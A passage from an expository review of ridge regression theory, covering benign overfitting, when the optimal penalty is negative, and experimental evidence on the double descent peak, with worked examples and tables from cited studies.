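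To preserve the signal, r₀, the total variance of all the features divided by the largest single variance, must also be small compared with n. Otherwise the tail shrinks the strong coefficients too much. In the example, r₀/n is 0.2 with 4,000 weak features of variance 0.0025 and 0.6 with 20,000 of them. Isotropic features with p far above n fail this condition because r₀ equals p. They spread the noise very thinly, but the fit loses nearly all the signal.

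These conditions are in tension, because the tail must be long and flat but have little total variance. Suppose there are infinitely many features and their variances do not change with n. If the variances fall as 1/i², r_k is about k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the term k*/n does not shrink to zero. If they fall more slowly, as 1/i^1.1, r_k is about 10k, and k* is still a fixed fraction of n. If they fall as 1/i or more slowly, their sum is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues show that among variances of the form 1/(i^α·ln^β(i + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1.

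The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the number of features, p, is finite and grows with n. If the variances of the main features fall exponentially and every direction also has a small extra variance ε, overfitting is benign when p grows faster than n while pε grows more slowly than n. But pε must not be exponentially small compared with n, or the tail will be too weak to act as a penalty. This is essentially the example with a few strong features and thousands of weak ones.

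Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the choice of norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies exact fits that minimise other norms and finds that benign overfitting can occur for Gaussian features but not for non-Gaussian ones, or the reverse. Its conditions for the usual sum of squares agree with those of Bartlett and colleagues.

### Combining λ with the penalty from the tail

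Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extend the analysis to fits with a penalty, and they no longer need the features to be independent along the principal directions. Let θᵢ be the true coefficient along direction i, and let T be the total variance of the tail. Up to constant factors, their upper bounds are

squared bias: (sum of vᵢθᵢ² for i > k) + (λ + T/n)²·(sum of θᵢ²/vᵢ for i ≤ k)

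variance: σ²·[k/n + (sum of vᵢ² for i > k)/(n(λ + T/n)²)]

The penalty λ enters the bounds only through the sum λ + T/n, so an explicit penalty has the same effect as an equal one supplied by the tail. The first part of the bias is the entire signal in the tail, because the fit learns essentially none of it. The weak features therefore help only by acting as a penalty. The bounds hold when the tail's part of XXᵀ + nλI has eigenvalues of similar size. Tsigler and Bartlett prove matching lower bounds under somewhat stronger assumptions.

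When the variances fall quickly, the tail provides too little regularization, so the analyst has to add a penalty, though it may be tiny. In one example, the variance of direction i is e^(−i/m), where m is the cube root of n. A penalty of about e^(−m) is enough for the error to vanish as n grows. This penalty is about 0.00005 for 1,000 training examples and 0.000000002 for 8,000.

When T/n is already large, a positive λ below T/n changes the bounds by at most a constant factor. When the tail is also very flat, a negative λ can reduce the bias without raising the variance much.

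### What a negative penalty does

When λ is negative, larger coefficients lower the penalty term in the ridge objective. If p exceeds n, the objective has no minimum, because coefficients along empty directions can grow without limit and without affecting the fit. The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still gives an estimate. It leaves the coefficients along empty directions at zero and multiplies the least-squares coefficient in every other direction by s/(s + λ), which is now greater than 1.

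For the two examples (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with the label 3, the minimum-norm fit is (1, 1, 2). Setting λ = −0.3 multiplies this fit by 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, giving (1.25, 1.25, 2.5), which predicts 3.75 instead of 3 for both training examples. A negative penalty makes the fit overshoot the training labels to make up for the shrinkage expected at new inputs.

A negative penalty does not correspond to any ridge prior, because λ = σ²/(nτ²) is negative only if one of the variances is negative. However, the effective ridge κ can stay positive when λ is negative. With 20,000 weak features, κ is 0.53 at λ = 0 and 0.16 at λ = −0.34, so the fit with the negative penalty still shrinks the signal on average.

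The penalty λ has to stay above minus the smallest positive sample variance, because the factor s/(s + λ) becomes infinite at that value and the coefficient changes sign below it. For γ above 1, a simple lower limit is −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use an exact limit, the value of λ at which D reaches 1. The two limits nearly agree in the example with 20,000 weak features, at −0.432 and −0.435, but they can be far apart. With four features per training example, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01, the simple limit is −0.01 and the exact one is −0.19.

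The next table gives the best penalty for the earlier example when λ can be negative. The last column shows how much label noise it takes to make the best λ positive.

| Weak features | Best λ | Test risk at best λ | Test risk at λ = 0 | Best λ is positive if σ² exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 1.05 |
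| 20,000 | −0.34 | 0.225 | 0.556 | 15 |

With 4,000 weak features, the tail supplies almost exactly the right amount of shrinkage. With 20,000, the negative penalty cuts the risk by more than half. In the hidden-variable model with 8,000 features, a penalty of −4.6 lowers the risk from 0.0037 to 0.0033. Zero, the best penalty in the earlier table, is therefore the best only among nonnegative penalties.

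### When the best penalty is negative

Kobak and colleagues had reported that the best ridge penalty can be negative on real data. Wu and Xu (2020) give conditions for this in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*. They let n and p grow together, with p larger than n, and compare the variance of the features along each principal direction with the average squared coefficient in that direction.

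A larger λ always reduces the variance of the fit, so label noise favours a positive penalty. The effect on bias depends on how the coefficients line up with the features:

- If the squared coefficients are larger in high-variance directions, the signal is aligned. Raising λ above zero increases the bias, and with little enough noise the best λ is negative.
- If the squared coefficients are smaller in high-variance directions, the signal is misaligned. The best λ is then positive even when the labels have no noise.
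- If the squared coefficients are unrelated to the variances, the best λ is positive whenever there is noise, and it has the same form as λ*.

Wu and Xu tested this on features with variance 5 in a quarter of the directions and 1 in the rest. They made each squared coefficient proportional to a power of the variance in its direction. Without noise, the best λ had the opposite sign to the exponent.

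Minimum-norm regression learns high-variance directions first. In the misaligned case, most of the signal lies in low-variance directions, so variation in those directions acts like label noise for the rest of the fit, and a penalty helps suppress it.

Wu and Xu also prove that the best λ is never negative when p is below n. Past the threshold, a negative λ can remain best at lower signal-to-noise ratios as γ grows. In the last column of the table, the limit on σ² likewise rises from 0.02 to 15 as weak features are added. Richards and colleagues prove that, for data with strong and weak features, the minimum-norm fit beats every positive penalty when the signal is aligned and the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, even though the labels are noisy.

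Patil and colleagues show that the best λ can be negative even when the alignment is imperfect. In one of their examples, neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, and the coefficient vector is an equal mix of the principal directions with the most and least variance, so the squared coefficients do not rise steadily with the variance. With σ² = 0.01, the best λ could still be negative, and with ten features per example it lay below the simple limit that Wu and Xu used.

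For a random signal with equal variance in every coefficient, the best penalty is still the positive λ* that Dobriban and Wager found, so a tail of weak features does not by itself justify a negative penalty. The signal must also be concentrated in the strong features, contrary to the ridge prior, which gives every coefficient the same variance.

If the analyst knows about this concentration, a better prior is more effective than a negative λ, which can only partly correct a prior that treats strong and weak features alike. Wu and Xu study ridge with a separate penalty weight for each principal direction and prove that, after tuning λ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the expected squared coefficients. In the example with 20,000 weak features, this means an infinite penalty on every weak feature, which removes them from the model and gives a risk of 0.108, compared with 0.225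 for the best single negative penalty.

### When the test data differ from the training data

Patil and colleagues also study test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. If only the distribution of the inputs changes and the coefficients are random with equal variances, the best λ stays at σ²γ/r². With this λ, ridge gives the best estimate of the coefficients wherever the new inputs lie, so an analyst can tune λ on data distributed like the training set.

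For a fixed coefficient vector, a shift in the inputs between training and test can change the sign of the best λ when p exceeds n. Patil and colleagues prove this for isotropic training features. The best λ is negative if the test inputs vary sufficiently more along the true coefficient vector than they do on average across directions, and the difference must be larger when the labels are noisier. Errors along the coefficient vector then add more to the test error, and shrinkage causes errors in that direction. When p is below n, a shift in the inputs alone never makes the best λ negative.

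The best ridge penalty can be negative on either side of the interpolation threshold if the true coefficients change between training and test data. Suppose they are β in the training data and 2β in the test data. With isotropic features and unlimited training data, ridge returns β/(1 + λ), so λ = −0.5 gives exactly 2β. Ullah and Welsh find a similar effect in experiments that add random inputs labelled zero to the training set. These examples pull the coefficients towards zero, and the best λ can be negative even when the features are few and independent.

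Patil and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits in MNIST images, and shifted the test data by leaving out some digits. The best λ fell from 1.03 with all digits present to 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. They also prove that if λ is tuned for the test distribution, the limiting risk never falls as p/n rises, provided the SNR and the test noise stay fixed. Tuning λ therefore prevents a peak even when the test data are shifted and the best penalty is negative.

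### Double descent as the penalty shrinks

Unequal features can also produce a double descent when the number of features stays fixed and only λ changes. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, show this for independent Gaussian features with p far below n. The test risk is then close to a sum of separate terms, one for each feature:

vθ²·(λ/(v + λ))² + (σ²/n)·v²/(v + λ)²

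where v is the feature's variance and θ its true coefficient. As λ falls from a large value, each term first falls, as the fit learns the coefficient, and then rises, as it picks up more noise. Features with different variances reach their low points at different values of λ, so the sum can fall, rise and fall again.

Yilmaz and Heckel illustrate this with two features, one with variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the other with variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. Both have a signal strength of 2.25. The following values come from their formula applied to a very noisy case, with σ²/n = 2.

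| λ | Error from the first feature | Error from the second feature | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 3.19 |
| 0.18 | 1.49 | 1.80 | 3.29 |
| 0.023 | 1.91 | 1.06 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

As λ falls from 0.7 to 0.18, the fit picks up noise in the first feature faster than it learns the second, so the error rises. An analyst who lowers λ from a high value and stops at the first rise would settle near 0.7 and miss the better value near 0.023.

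Giving each feature its own penalty of σ²/(nθ²) removes the bump. The penalties are 0.89 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second. The risk falls to 2.12, well below the lowest risk for any single λ.

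## Simulations and controlled experiments on the peak

According to the formulas, the peak arises because the fit amplifies errors in the training labels along directions in which the training inputs vary little. Experimenters can test this explanation by removing one factor at a time and checking whether the peak disappears.

### Three ingredients

*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) begins with polynomial regression on a single input, using from 1 to 200 Legendre polynomials as features. As p approaches n, the fitted curve swings more widely between the training points. The swings shrink again as p grows past n.

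To find out what produces the swings, Schaeffer and colleagues write the labels as Xβ + e, where β is the best possible linear model and e lists its errors on the training examples. These errors need not be random. They can come from noise, from a nonlinear relationship or from features missing from the table. For a new input x, the gap between the fitted prediction and the best linear one contains a sum over the directions with data, with one term for each:

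(1/g)·(x·v)·(u·e)

Here g is a singular value of X, v is the matching direction in feature space, and u is a unit vector that gives the relative positions of the training examples along v. Squaring the sum and averaging over noise and new inputs gives the variance of the unpenalised fit. When p exceeds n, the gap also includes an error from directions in which the training examples have no component.

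A term is large only if the direction is thin, the new input extends along it, and the best model's errors correlate with the training inputs' positions along it. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the best model's errors on them are 0.1 and −0.1. The exact fit's coefficients are then off by 0.1 and −2, so its prediction at (1, 1) is off by −1.9. At (1, 0.05), which lies between the training inputs, the two coefficient errors cancel. If the second training input were (1, 1), the second coefficient would be off by only −0.2. If the best model made no errors on the training inputs, the exact fit would match it everywhere.

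Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the peak in one synthetic dataset and three real ones, on California housing, diabetes and life expectancy. They kept the features fixed and varied the number of training examples. In all four, the test error of the unpenalised fit spiked at n = p. They then took away the three factors separately:

- To remove the thin directions, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, so that the fit ignored those directions. They tried several cutoffs.
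- To keep new inputs away from the thin directions, they projected the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary most.
- To remove the errors of the best linear model, they fitted one to the whole dataset and replaced every label with its prediction.

Each change alone prevented the peak in all four datasets. The web version, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, states only that the first two shrink or remove the peak.

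An analyst can make only the first change, since nobody can choose the new inputs or make the true relationship linear. Ridge works like the cutoff. It replaces 1/g with g/(g² + nλ), which never exceeds 1/(2√(nλ)). With 100 examples and λ = 0.01, no direction can multiply the errors by more than 0.5, however thin it is.

The researchers also strengthened the factors. When they altered the training data so that the errors lined up with the directions in which the data varied least, the test error rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 while the training error stayed the same.

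The error formula is an identity, so these experiments could hardly have come out differently. They show that ordinary tabular datasets have directions with little enough variation, and large enough errors, to make the peak obvious. They provide less evidence about the second descent. In ICLR Blogposts, "double descent" means only the spike at the threshold. Past the threshold, the test error was low on three of the datasets but not on the life expectancy data, where the model needed information from directions in which the training data did not vary.

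The third factor explains why a peak can appear in noiseless data. In the Fourier model of Xu and colleagues, the omitted features alone make the limiting risk infinite at p = n. If a quarter of the rows serve as examples and 26% of the columns as features, their noiseless formula gives 19 times the null risk. Including all the columns lowers the risk to 0.75 times the null risk.

Belkin and colleagues simulated a similar case in 2019, fitting periodic functions to 256 examples. The error, averaged over 20 runs, peaked at 256 features with or without noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) found that noisy data strongly influence whether double descent occurs in neural networks.

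### The 2019 experiments

In their 2019 paper, Belkin and colleagues mainly trained three kinds of model on subsets of the MNIST digit images.

Random Fourier features gave the clearest curve. Each feature applies a wave function to a random weighted sum of the pixels, and training adjusts only the coefficients on the features, so this is linear regression. With 10,000 images, the test error and the norm of the coefficients both peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below that of the best small model. The curve had the same shape on two other image datasets, one speech dataset, and one text dataset.

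The second model was a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images. Each image had ten outputs, which gave the network 40,000 values to fit, so Belkin and colleagues put the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, because otherwise the training error did not fall steadily with size. Above it, they started every network from fresh random weights. The step-size and stopping rules also changed at the threshold.

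For the third, they grew a single decision tree until it could have one leaf per training example, then enlarged the model by averaging more and more such trees into a forest.

Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that all three designs change the method at the threshold. The random-features experiment chooses the smallest coefficients only past the threshold, which amounts to switching on regularisation there. The tree experiment starts averaging at the threshold, and averaging is known to help. The network experiment stops reusing weights there. Shah read the test loss at the threshold as about 0.55 with reused weights and 0.35 without, and the accuracy as 80% with reuse and 85% without. Belkin and colleagues called the peak without reuse "clearly discernible", but Shah thought it could be noise. Because practitioners regularise at every model size, Shah expected no double descent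 in practice.

### How the objection fares

For random features, the objection is correct about the second descent but does not explain the peak. The same minimum-norm rule applies on both sides of the threshold, although below it there is only one solution to choose. The error also rises before the threshold, where the procedure does not change.

Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*. They fitted random features to 3,000 MNIST images with the same ridge penalty at every model size. With a very small penalty, the peak and the second descent appeared even though the regularisation never switched on or off. As they raised the penalty, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily with size. Shah's expectation about practice therefore holds if the penalty is large enough, which agrees with the results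 for tuned ridge.

Sa-Couto and colleagues also tested what the second descent depends on by pulling the coefficients towards a random point at distance R from the origin instead of towards zero. They kept the penalty at about 3 × 10⁻¹². Models past the threshold still fitted the training data, but their test error grew with R until the second descent disappeared.

The isotropic formulas predict something close to this. With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, if the squared distance between the centre of the prior and the true coefficients is 25, the risk falls only briefly after the peak, to 9 at γ = 1.25. It then climbs to 22.6 at γ = 10, compared with 3.7 when the centre is at zero. Noise causes the peak wherever the centre lies, but a lasting second descent requires a centre reasonably close to the true coefficients.

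For the networks, the evidence supports Shah. Sa-Couto and colleagues repeated the design on 4,200 MNIST images but kept reusing weights past the threshold. The test error continued to rise, with no visible change at the threshold. When they moved the point at which reuse stopped, the second descent moved with it. So in this design, the change of starting weights produces the descent. They suggest that a network with inherited weights has in effect trained for much longer, so switching to fresh weights works like early stopping.

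The tree experiment has the same weakness. In *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, Buschjäger and Morik (2021) kept the number of trees at 256 and varied only the maximum number of leaves per tree, from 2 to 16,384. They used five datasets with 15,000 to 45,000 examples. The forest's test error fell without a peak on four datasets, and the forest overfit slightly on the fifth. Single trees mostly followed a U shape and then levelled off. Averaging therefore best explains the second descent in the original curve. Buschjäger and Morik also dispute the measure of forest size used for that curve.

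None of this rules out double descent in networks. Shah at first dismissed the 2019 paper but changed position after Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern in networks without this switch in training. Most of their results, however, needed 10–20% of the training labels to be wrong. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-Off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) measured bias and variance separately. As networks became wider, bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell, which can produce a peak without any change in the training procedure.

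Shah also proposed an explanation that matches the linear theory when the penalty is very weak. In this explanation, each training example fixes the model in one direction, so at the threshold the examples fix it in every direction. Regularisation can simplify the model only when the examples leave some directions unfixed. In linear regression, this is true only for a very weak penalty, because a stronger one also works at the threshold.

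### Outliers in the training data

The residual errors in these experiments were mostly modest, but Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, made some much larger. Each simulated training set had 50 examples and between 5 and 5,000 Gaussian features, of which 20 affected the labels. In 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows, Werner added 100 either to the label or to a tenth of the feature values. Werner left the test data clean and ran each setting 500 times.

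With clean data and an SNR of 2 or 5, the minimum-norm fit's error was lowest at 20 features and peaked at 50, then fell and levelled off above the earlier minimum. Outliers in the features barely changed this curve. Outliers in the labels removed the first descent, so the error rose from the smallest model to the peak at 50 features and then fell. At 5,000 features, Werner found the error comparable to that of a fit to clean data and lower than that of several methods designed to resist outliers. Werner calls this robustness surprising.

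The exact formulas for Gaussian features make it less so. Shifting 10% of the labels by 100 adds 1,000 to their average squared error, which acts as extra noise variance. The table gives the resulting test risk for an SNR of 5, with r² = 20 and σ² = 4.

| Features p | Clean labels | 10% of labels shifted by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 131 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 692 |
| 40 | 18 | 4,462 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,034 |
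| 500 | 18 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 30 |

Both columns approach the null risk of 20, because 5,000 equally varying features dilute both the signal and the effect of the outliers. At that size the fit keeps only 1% of the signal, so in this set-up a huge model protects against outliers mainly by learning very little. With contaminated labels, it still does worse than predicting zero. Werner did not include a tuned ridge penalty in the comparison, but ridge on the 20 relevant features, with a penalty of about 20, would have a risk of about 19.

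Two of Werner's variations are consistent with this reading. When every feature had a mean of 5 instead of 0, the error under label outliers no longer fell below its level for small models. This is likely because the features then share a large common component, which acts as an intercept. The fitted model can use it to add the average shift of the labels, 10 in the case above, to every new prediction.

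In another variation, Werner used a robust method to pick out 25 of the 50 examples as clean, then computed the minimum-norm fit to those. With half of the labels contaminated, the peak moved to 20 features. This is close to the expected threshold of p = 25 for 25 examples, as the nearest sizes in the simulation were 20 and 30. With fewer outliers or none, this method showed no clear peak.

Replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, made the peak much lower. But outliers in the features could move the peak from 50 features to as many as 500, and for large p the ordinary minimum-norm fit did better than the Huber fit.

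### Reconstructing ocean temperatures

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, added and removed causes of the double descent peak in a practical problem. Engineers often want to reconstruct a whole field, such as ocean surface temperature, from a few sensors. They first extract a small number of typical spatial patterns, called modes, from past data, then use the sensor readings to estimate how much of each mode is present. This is a linear regression in which the sensors are the examples and the modes are the features.

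The data were 1,727 weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid cells. Klishin and colleagues used 100 modes and up to 200 sensors, and tested all 16 combinations of four choices:

- an algorithm places the sensors, or they go to random locations;
- the maps are complete, or contain only the 100 modes in the model;
- the sensors are noisy, or exact;
- the estimate is unpenalised, or uses a ridge penalty.

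Without a penalty, the error spiked near 100 sensors whenever the readings contained something the model could not represent, either noise or omitted modes. Without noise or omitted modes, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps exactly. Klishin and colleagues describe the spike as the result of a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". The signal corresponds to the residual errors of Schaeffer and colleagues, and the amplifier to the thin directions. The error at the spike was about 10 times the normal variation of the data with well-placed sensors and more than 100 times with random ones. The ridge penalty removed the spike in every combination. With the penalty, a few random sensors were enough to bring the relative error below 0.5, and the error kept falling slowly as more were added.

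With random sensors and noisy readings, the error also jumped at the 24th sensor, far below the threshold of 100, where comparing the numbers of features and examples would not predict a spike. That sensor happened to be at a location where the 100 modes hardly vary, so it added a very thin direction by itself. Without noise the jump disappeared, because the omitted modes hardly vary there either. A thin direction therefore raises the error only when noise or omitted modes contribute along it, and a single bad example can add such a direction well away from p = n.

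Klishin and colleagues then derived a formula for the whole error curve from the modes, the sensor locations and the noise level. The formula has no adjustable parameters and does not assume random features, yet it reproduced all 16 curves, including their small jumps. This match is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the disappearance of a peak, since many unrelated changes could cause that.

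In this study, the ridge penalty gives each mode its own prior variance, estimated from past maps, so it penalises weaker modes more heavily. The penalty's overall strength did not need to be exact, but weaker penalties brought back a peak in the error near 100 sensors, and stronger ones gave smooth curves with somewhat higher error.

In a second study, the reconstruction was one step in a simulation of a wave equation, and its errors fed into the next time step. When the numbers of sensors and modes were equal and greater than four, the formula gave an unpenalised error of about a million times the normal variation, even with well-placed sensors and only 0.1% noise. The ridge penalty kept the error small. In the full simulation, some runs diverged even with the penalty when the two numbers were close. With six modes for the nonlinear part of the equation, the unpenalised runs diverged much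 earlier than the penalised ones.

### How often the conditions occur together

These experiments identify causes of the peak within set-ups that the researchers built, often to produce one. They don't show how often an analyst would encounter a peak in practice. On their three real tables, Schaeffer and colleagues reached the threshold by training on only as many rows as the table has columns, which someone with the full table would have no reason to do.

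In reduced-order modelling, convention can also put people at the threshold. According to Klishin and colleagues, practitioners commonly use exactly as many sensors as modes, which is the worst possible choice without a penalty. Using fewer sensors can then reduce the error. They note that earlier benchmarks and the documentation of a popular software package already showed the spike but did not discuss it as a phenomenon of its own.

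The conditions for the peak seem to be less common in deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is no longer expected under standard practices such as early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Belkin and colleagues had warned that a coarse search can miss the peak because it occupies a narrow range of model sizes. They also estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes. Many networks trained on ImageNet at the time were smaller.

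## Evidence from real datasets with more features than examples

Tables of gene activity often have far more columns than rows, so a regression that uses every column is well past the interpolation threshold. In theory, a ridge penalty can stop helping there for two reasons. The low-variance features may already supply enough shrinkage, or the fit may capture so little signal that no penalty changes its error much. The penalty does stop helping on some real datasets, but we can't determine the reason from a curve of error against λ alone.

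### Gene activity and liver chemistry in 64 rats

In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used a public dataset with the activity of 3,116 genes and ten chemical measurements for each of 64 rats. They standardised every variable and used ridge regression to predict each chemical measurement from gene activity. They scored each penalty λ by tenfold cross-validation, which splits the rats into ten groups and predicts each group from a fit to the other nine.

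With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive λ, and smaller penalties gave much larger errors. The curves looked similar with 75 genes. With all 3,116 genes, where γ is 49, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ the researchers tried. Four others had a minimum at an intermediate λ, but their error near λ = 0 was almost as low. Kobak and colleagues saw the same effect in several other genomics datasets and believe it is general.

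The ten measurements come from the same 64 rats, so they are not independent confirmations. The search covered only positive penalties, so the gene data can't show that a negative one would do better.

A flat curve near λ = 0 would not be surprising. If the 3,116 genes were isotropic, the sample variances would lie between 36 and 64 in every direction in which the data vary, and a penalty of 1 would hardly change the fit. But the fit would then keep only about 2% of the signal. With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the null risk would be 4, and the test risk would be 3.939 without a penalty and 3.935 with the best one. That difference would be too small to detect with 64 rats.

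In the gene data, a very large λ amounts to predicting the average. For the five measurements with the lowest error at the smallest λ, the almost unpenalised fit had therefore learned enough to do better than predicting the average. Kobak and colleagues believe that a few high-variance directions predict the chemistry measurements, while the many low-variance ones act as a penalty. An analyst could test this by removing the low-variance directions and checking whether a positive λ becomes useful again. Kobak and colleagues did not report that test on the gene data, but built a simulation that produces the same pattern.

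### A simulation with one strong direction

In the simulation, every pair of features has the same weak positive correlation and every feature has the same coefficient. The whole signal therefore lies along the features' one common component, which has variance 1 + 0.1p. The other p − 1 directions have variance 1. There are 64 examples and the SNR is 10. The table gives large-sample values from the κ formula, with σ² = 1.

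| Features p | Best λ | Test risk at best λ | Test risk at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 3.6 |
| 75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 5.9 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | −2.35 | 0.243 | 0.257 |

The simulations agree closely. Kobak and colleagues omit the 1/n from the ridge objective. After conversion, their best penalty is 0.48 for 50 features and −2.3 for 1,000, and it becomes negative at about 600 features.

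With 50 features, ridge cuts the test risk to a seventh of its unpenalized value. With 1,000, no positive penalty helps, and the best negative one lowers the risk by only about 5%, so in this example the analyst can leave the penalty out. This result also depends on the correlation between features. When Kobak and colleagues removed the correlation, the best λ was γ/SNR, which keeps rising with p.

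To prove that the best penalty can fall below zero, they differentiated the expected risk with respect to λ at λ = 0. If the feature covariance is I + cββᵀ, the derivative is, up to a positive factor,

cP₁(‖β‖² − P₀) − cσ²P₂ − σ²·E[sum of 1/g⁴]

where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values g of X. P₀ is the average squared length of the part of β that lies in directions with data. P₁ and P₂ are the same average with each direction weighted by 1/g² and 1/g⁴.

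The first term is the harm from further shrinking a signal that the fit has already shrunk too much. It is positive because, past the threshold, the data never determine all of β. The other two terms are the benefit of damping noise. Near p = n, some singular values are tiny, so the last term is very large and a positive penalty helps. If n stays fixed while p grows, the last term falls as 1/p² and the other two only as 1/p. The second term is about a hundredth of the first in this example, so the derivative eventually becomes positive, and raising λ above zero then increases the risk.

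The proof assumes that the signal lies exactly along the direction of highest variance. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that real data never match this assumption perfectly. They expect approximate alignment to be common, because regression on only the high-variance principal directions works well on many datasets with more features than examples.

### Random features in place of a penalty

Weak features act approximately like a ridge penalty on the strong ones, and Kobak and colleagues proved that the match becomes exact in the limit. When q independent random features with mean zero and variance nλ/q are added to the data, the minimum-norm fit's predictions and its coefficients on the original features converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ as q grows.

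They tested this on the simulated data with 50 features, giving the added features the total variance that corresponds to the best λ. The error rose as the total number of features approached 64, then fell. With about 200 random features, it was very close to the error of the best ridge fit. When each added feature instead had a variance of 1, the error was lowest at a particular number of added features, and beyond roughly that number the best λ was negative. Irrelevant low-variance features can therefore produce the pattern in the gene data, though this does not establish that they did.

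In their last experiment, the best penalty on real inputs was negative. They predicted the value of a handwritten digit using 2,000 random Fourier features of 64 MNIST images. Across 80 of 100 training sets, the average test error was lowest at a λ of about −1.25. They excluded the other 20 because each had a direction with a sample variance below 1.56, which limits how negative λ can be. Across all 100 sets, the average error stopped falling at about −0.55. Excluding those sets is legitimate because an analyst can calculate the sample variances before choosing λ, although a positive penalty doesn't require this check.

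### Reducing a penalty that is too heavy

*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) reports larger gains from "negative regularization", but in most of its results "negative" refers to any reduction of a positive baseline penalty λ₀, not to the total penalty. In one case the baseline is 0.2 and the best adjustment is −0.196, which leaves a total penalty of 0.004, still positive.

In Kim and Oh's simplified model, slightly reducing the baseline penalty lowers the risk when Timmermans and Alvarez's formula for the best λ, evaluated at λ₀ with the true feature variances, gives a value smaller than λ₀.

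Kim and Oh took the inputs of real datasets, compressed them to a few principal directions, and generated artificial labels. They compared an automatic rule that could only keep or raise the baseline with one that could also lower it. The table shows how much the second rule reduced the root-mean-square prediction error.

| Location of the signal | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly low-variance directions | 50% | 21% |
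| Balanced | 42% | 12% |
| Mostly high-variance directions | 33% | 7% |

These gains depend on how excessive the baseline penalty was. In a fully synthetic experiment with four settings, allowing a lower penalty halved the mean squared error in one setting and slightly increased it in the other three.

Kim and Oh also tried penalties below zero, in a synthetic regression with 12 features. The test error was 0.148 at λ = 0.05, 0.150 at zero, 0.152 at −0.005 and 0.477 at −0.018. Their definition allows a negative λ only if the training inputs vary in every direction, which is impossible when p is above n. The result therefore agrees with Wu and Xu's proof that the best λ is never negative when p is below n.

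Kim and Oh find the largest gains when the signal lies in low-variance directions, whereas the result from Kobak and colleagues requires it to lie in high-variance ones. These findings are compatible because an excessive positive penalty does the most damage along low-variance directions. Kim and Oh chose where to put the signal, so their experiments don't show where it lies in real datasets.

### Twelve months of returns and 12,000 features

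A dispute in finance concerns a far more extreme ratio of features to examples. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast the US stock market's excess return (its return above that of a risk-free asset) for the next month. They turned 15 variables, including the dividend–price ratio, inflation and the previous month's return, into up to 12,000 random Fourier features. They fitted the model to as few as 12 months of data, so γ reached 1,000. The forecast determines how much an investor holds in the market each month.

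The investor's results improved as the model grew, a pattern Kelly and colleagues call the "virtue of complexity". In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), they report the same pattern in every asset class they studied, including in models with fewer than 20 observations.

One measure of success is the information ratio, which is the average return not explained by holding the market, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return. For the minimum-norm fit with 12 months and 12,000 features, the published annual ratio is about 0.30, with a t-statistic of 2.8. (A t-statistic above about 2 is the usual standard for ruling out chance.)

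The best results came at a penalty of λ = 1,000. This is a moderate penalty here, since the features are standardised and γ is also 1,000, which makes the approximate shrinkage factor γ/(γ + λ) one half.

### The forecast as an average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduced these results but disputes their cause. The argument starts from the formula for the minimum-norm prediction at a new input x:

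x·b = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx

The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window, and the weights depend only on the features. In the earlier example with training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the weights for the new input (1, 1, 0) are both 1/3. Both labels are 3, so the prediction is 2.

Every least-squares or ridge forecast has this form, including the good ones, so the form alone is no objection. The quality of the forecast depends on which months receive the weight. With thousands of random Fourier features, the inner product of two months' features is close to exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the months in the 15 original variables. The inner product is about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1, so months that resemble the current one receive most of the weight.

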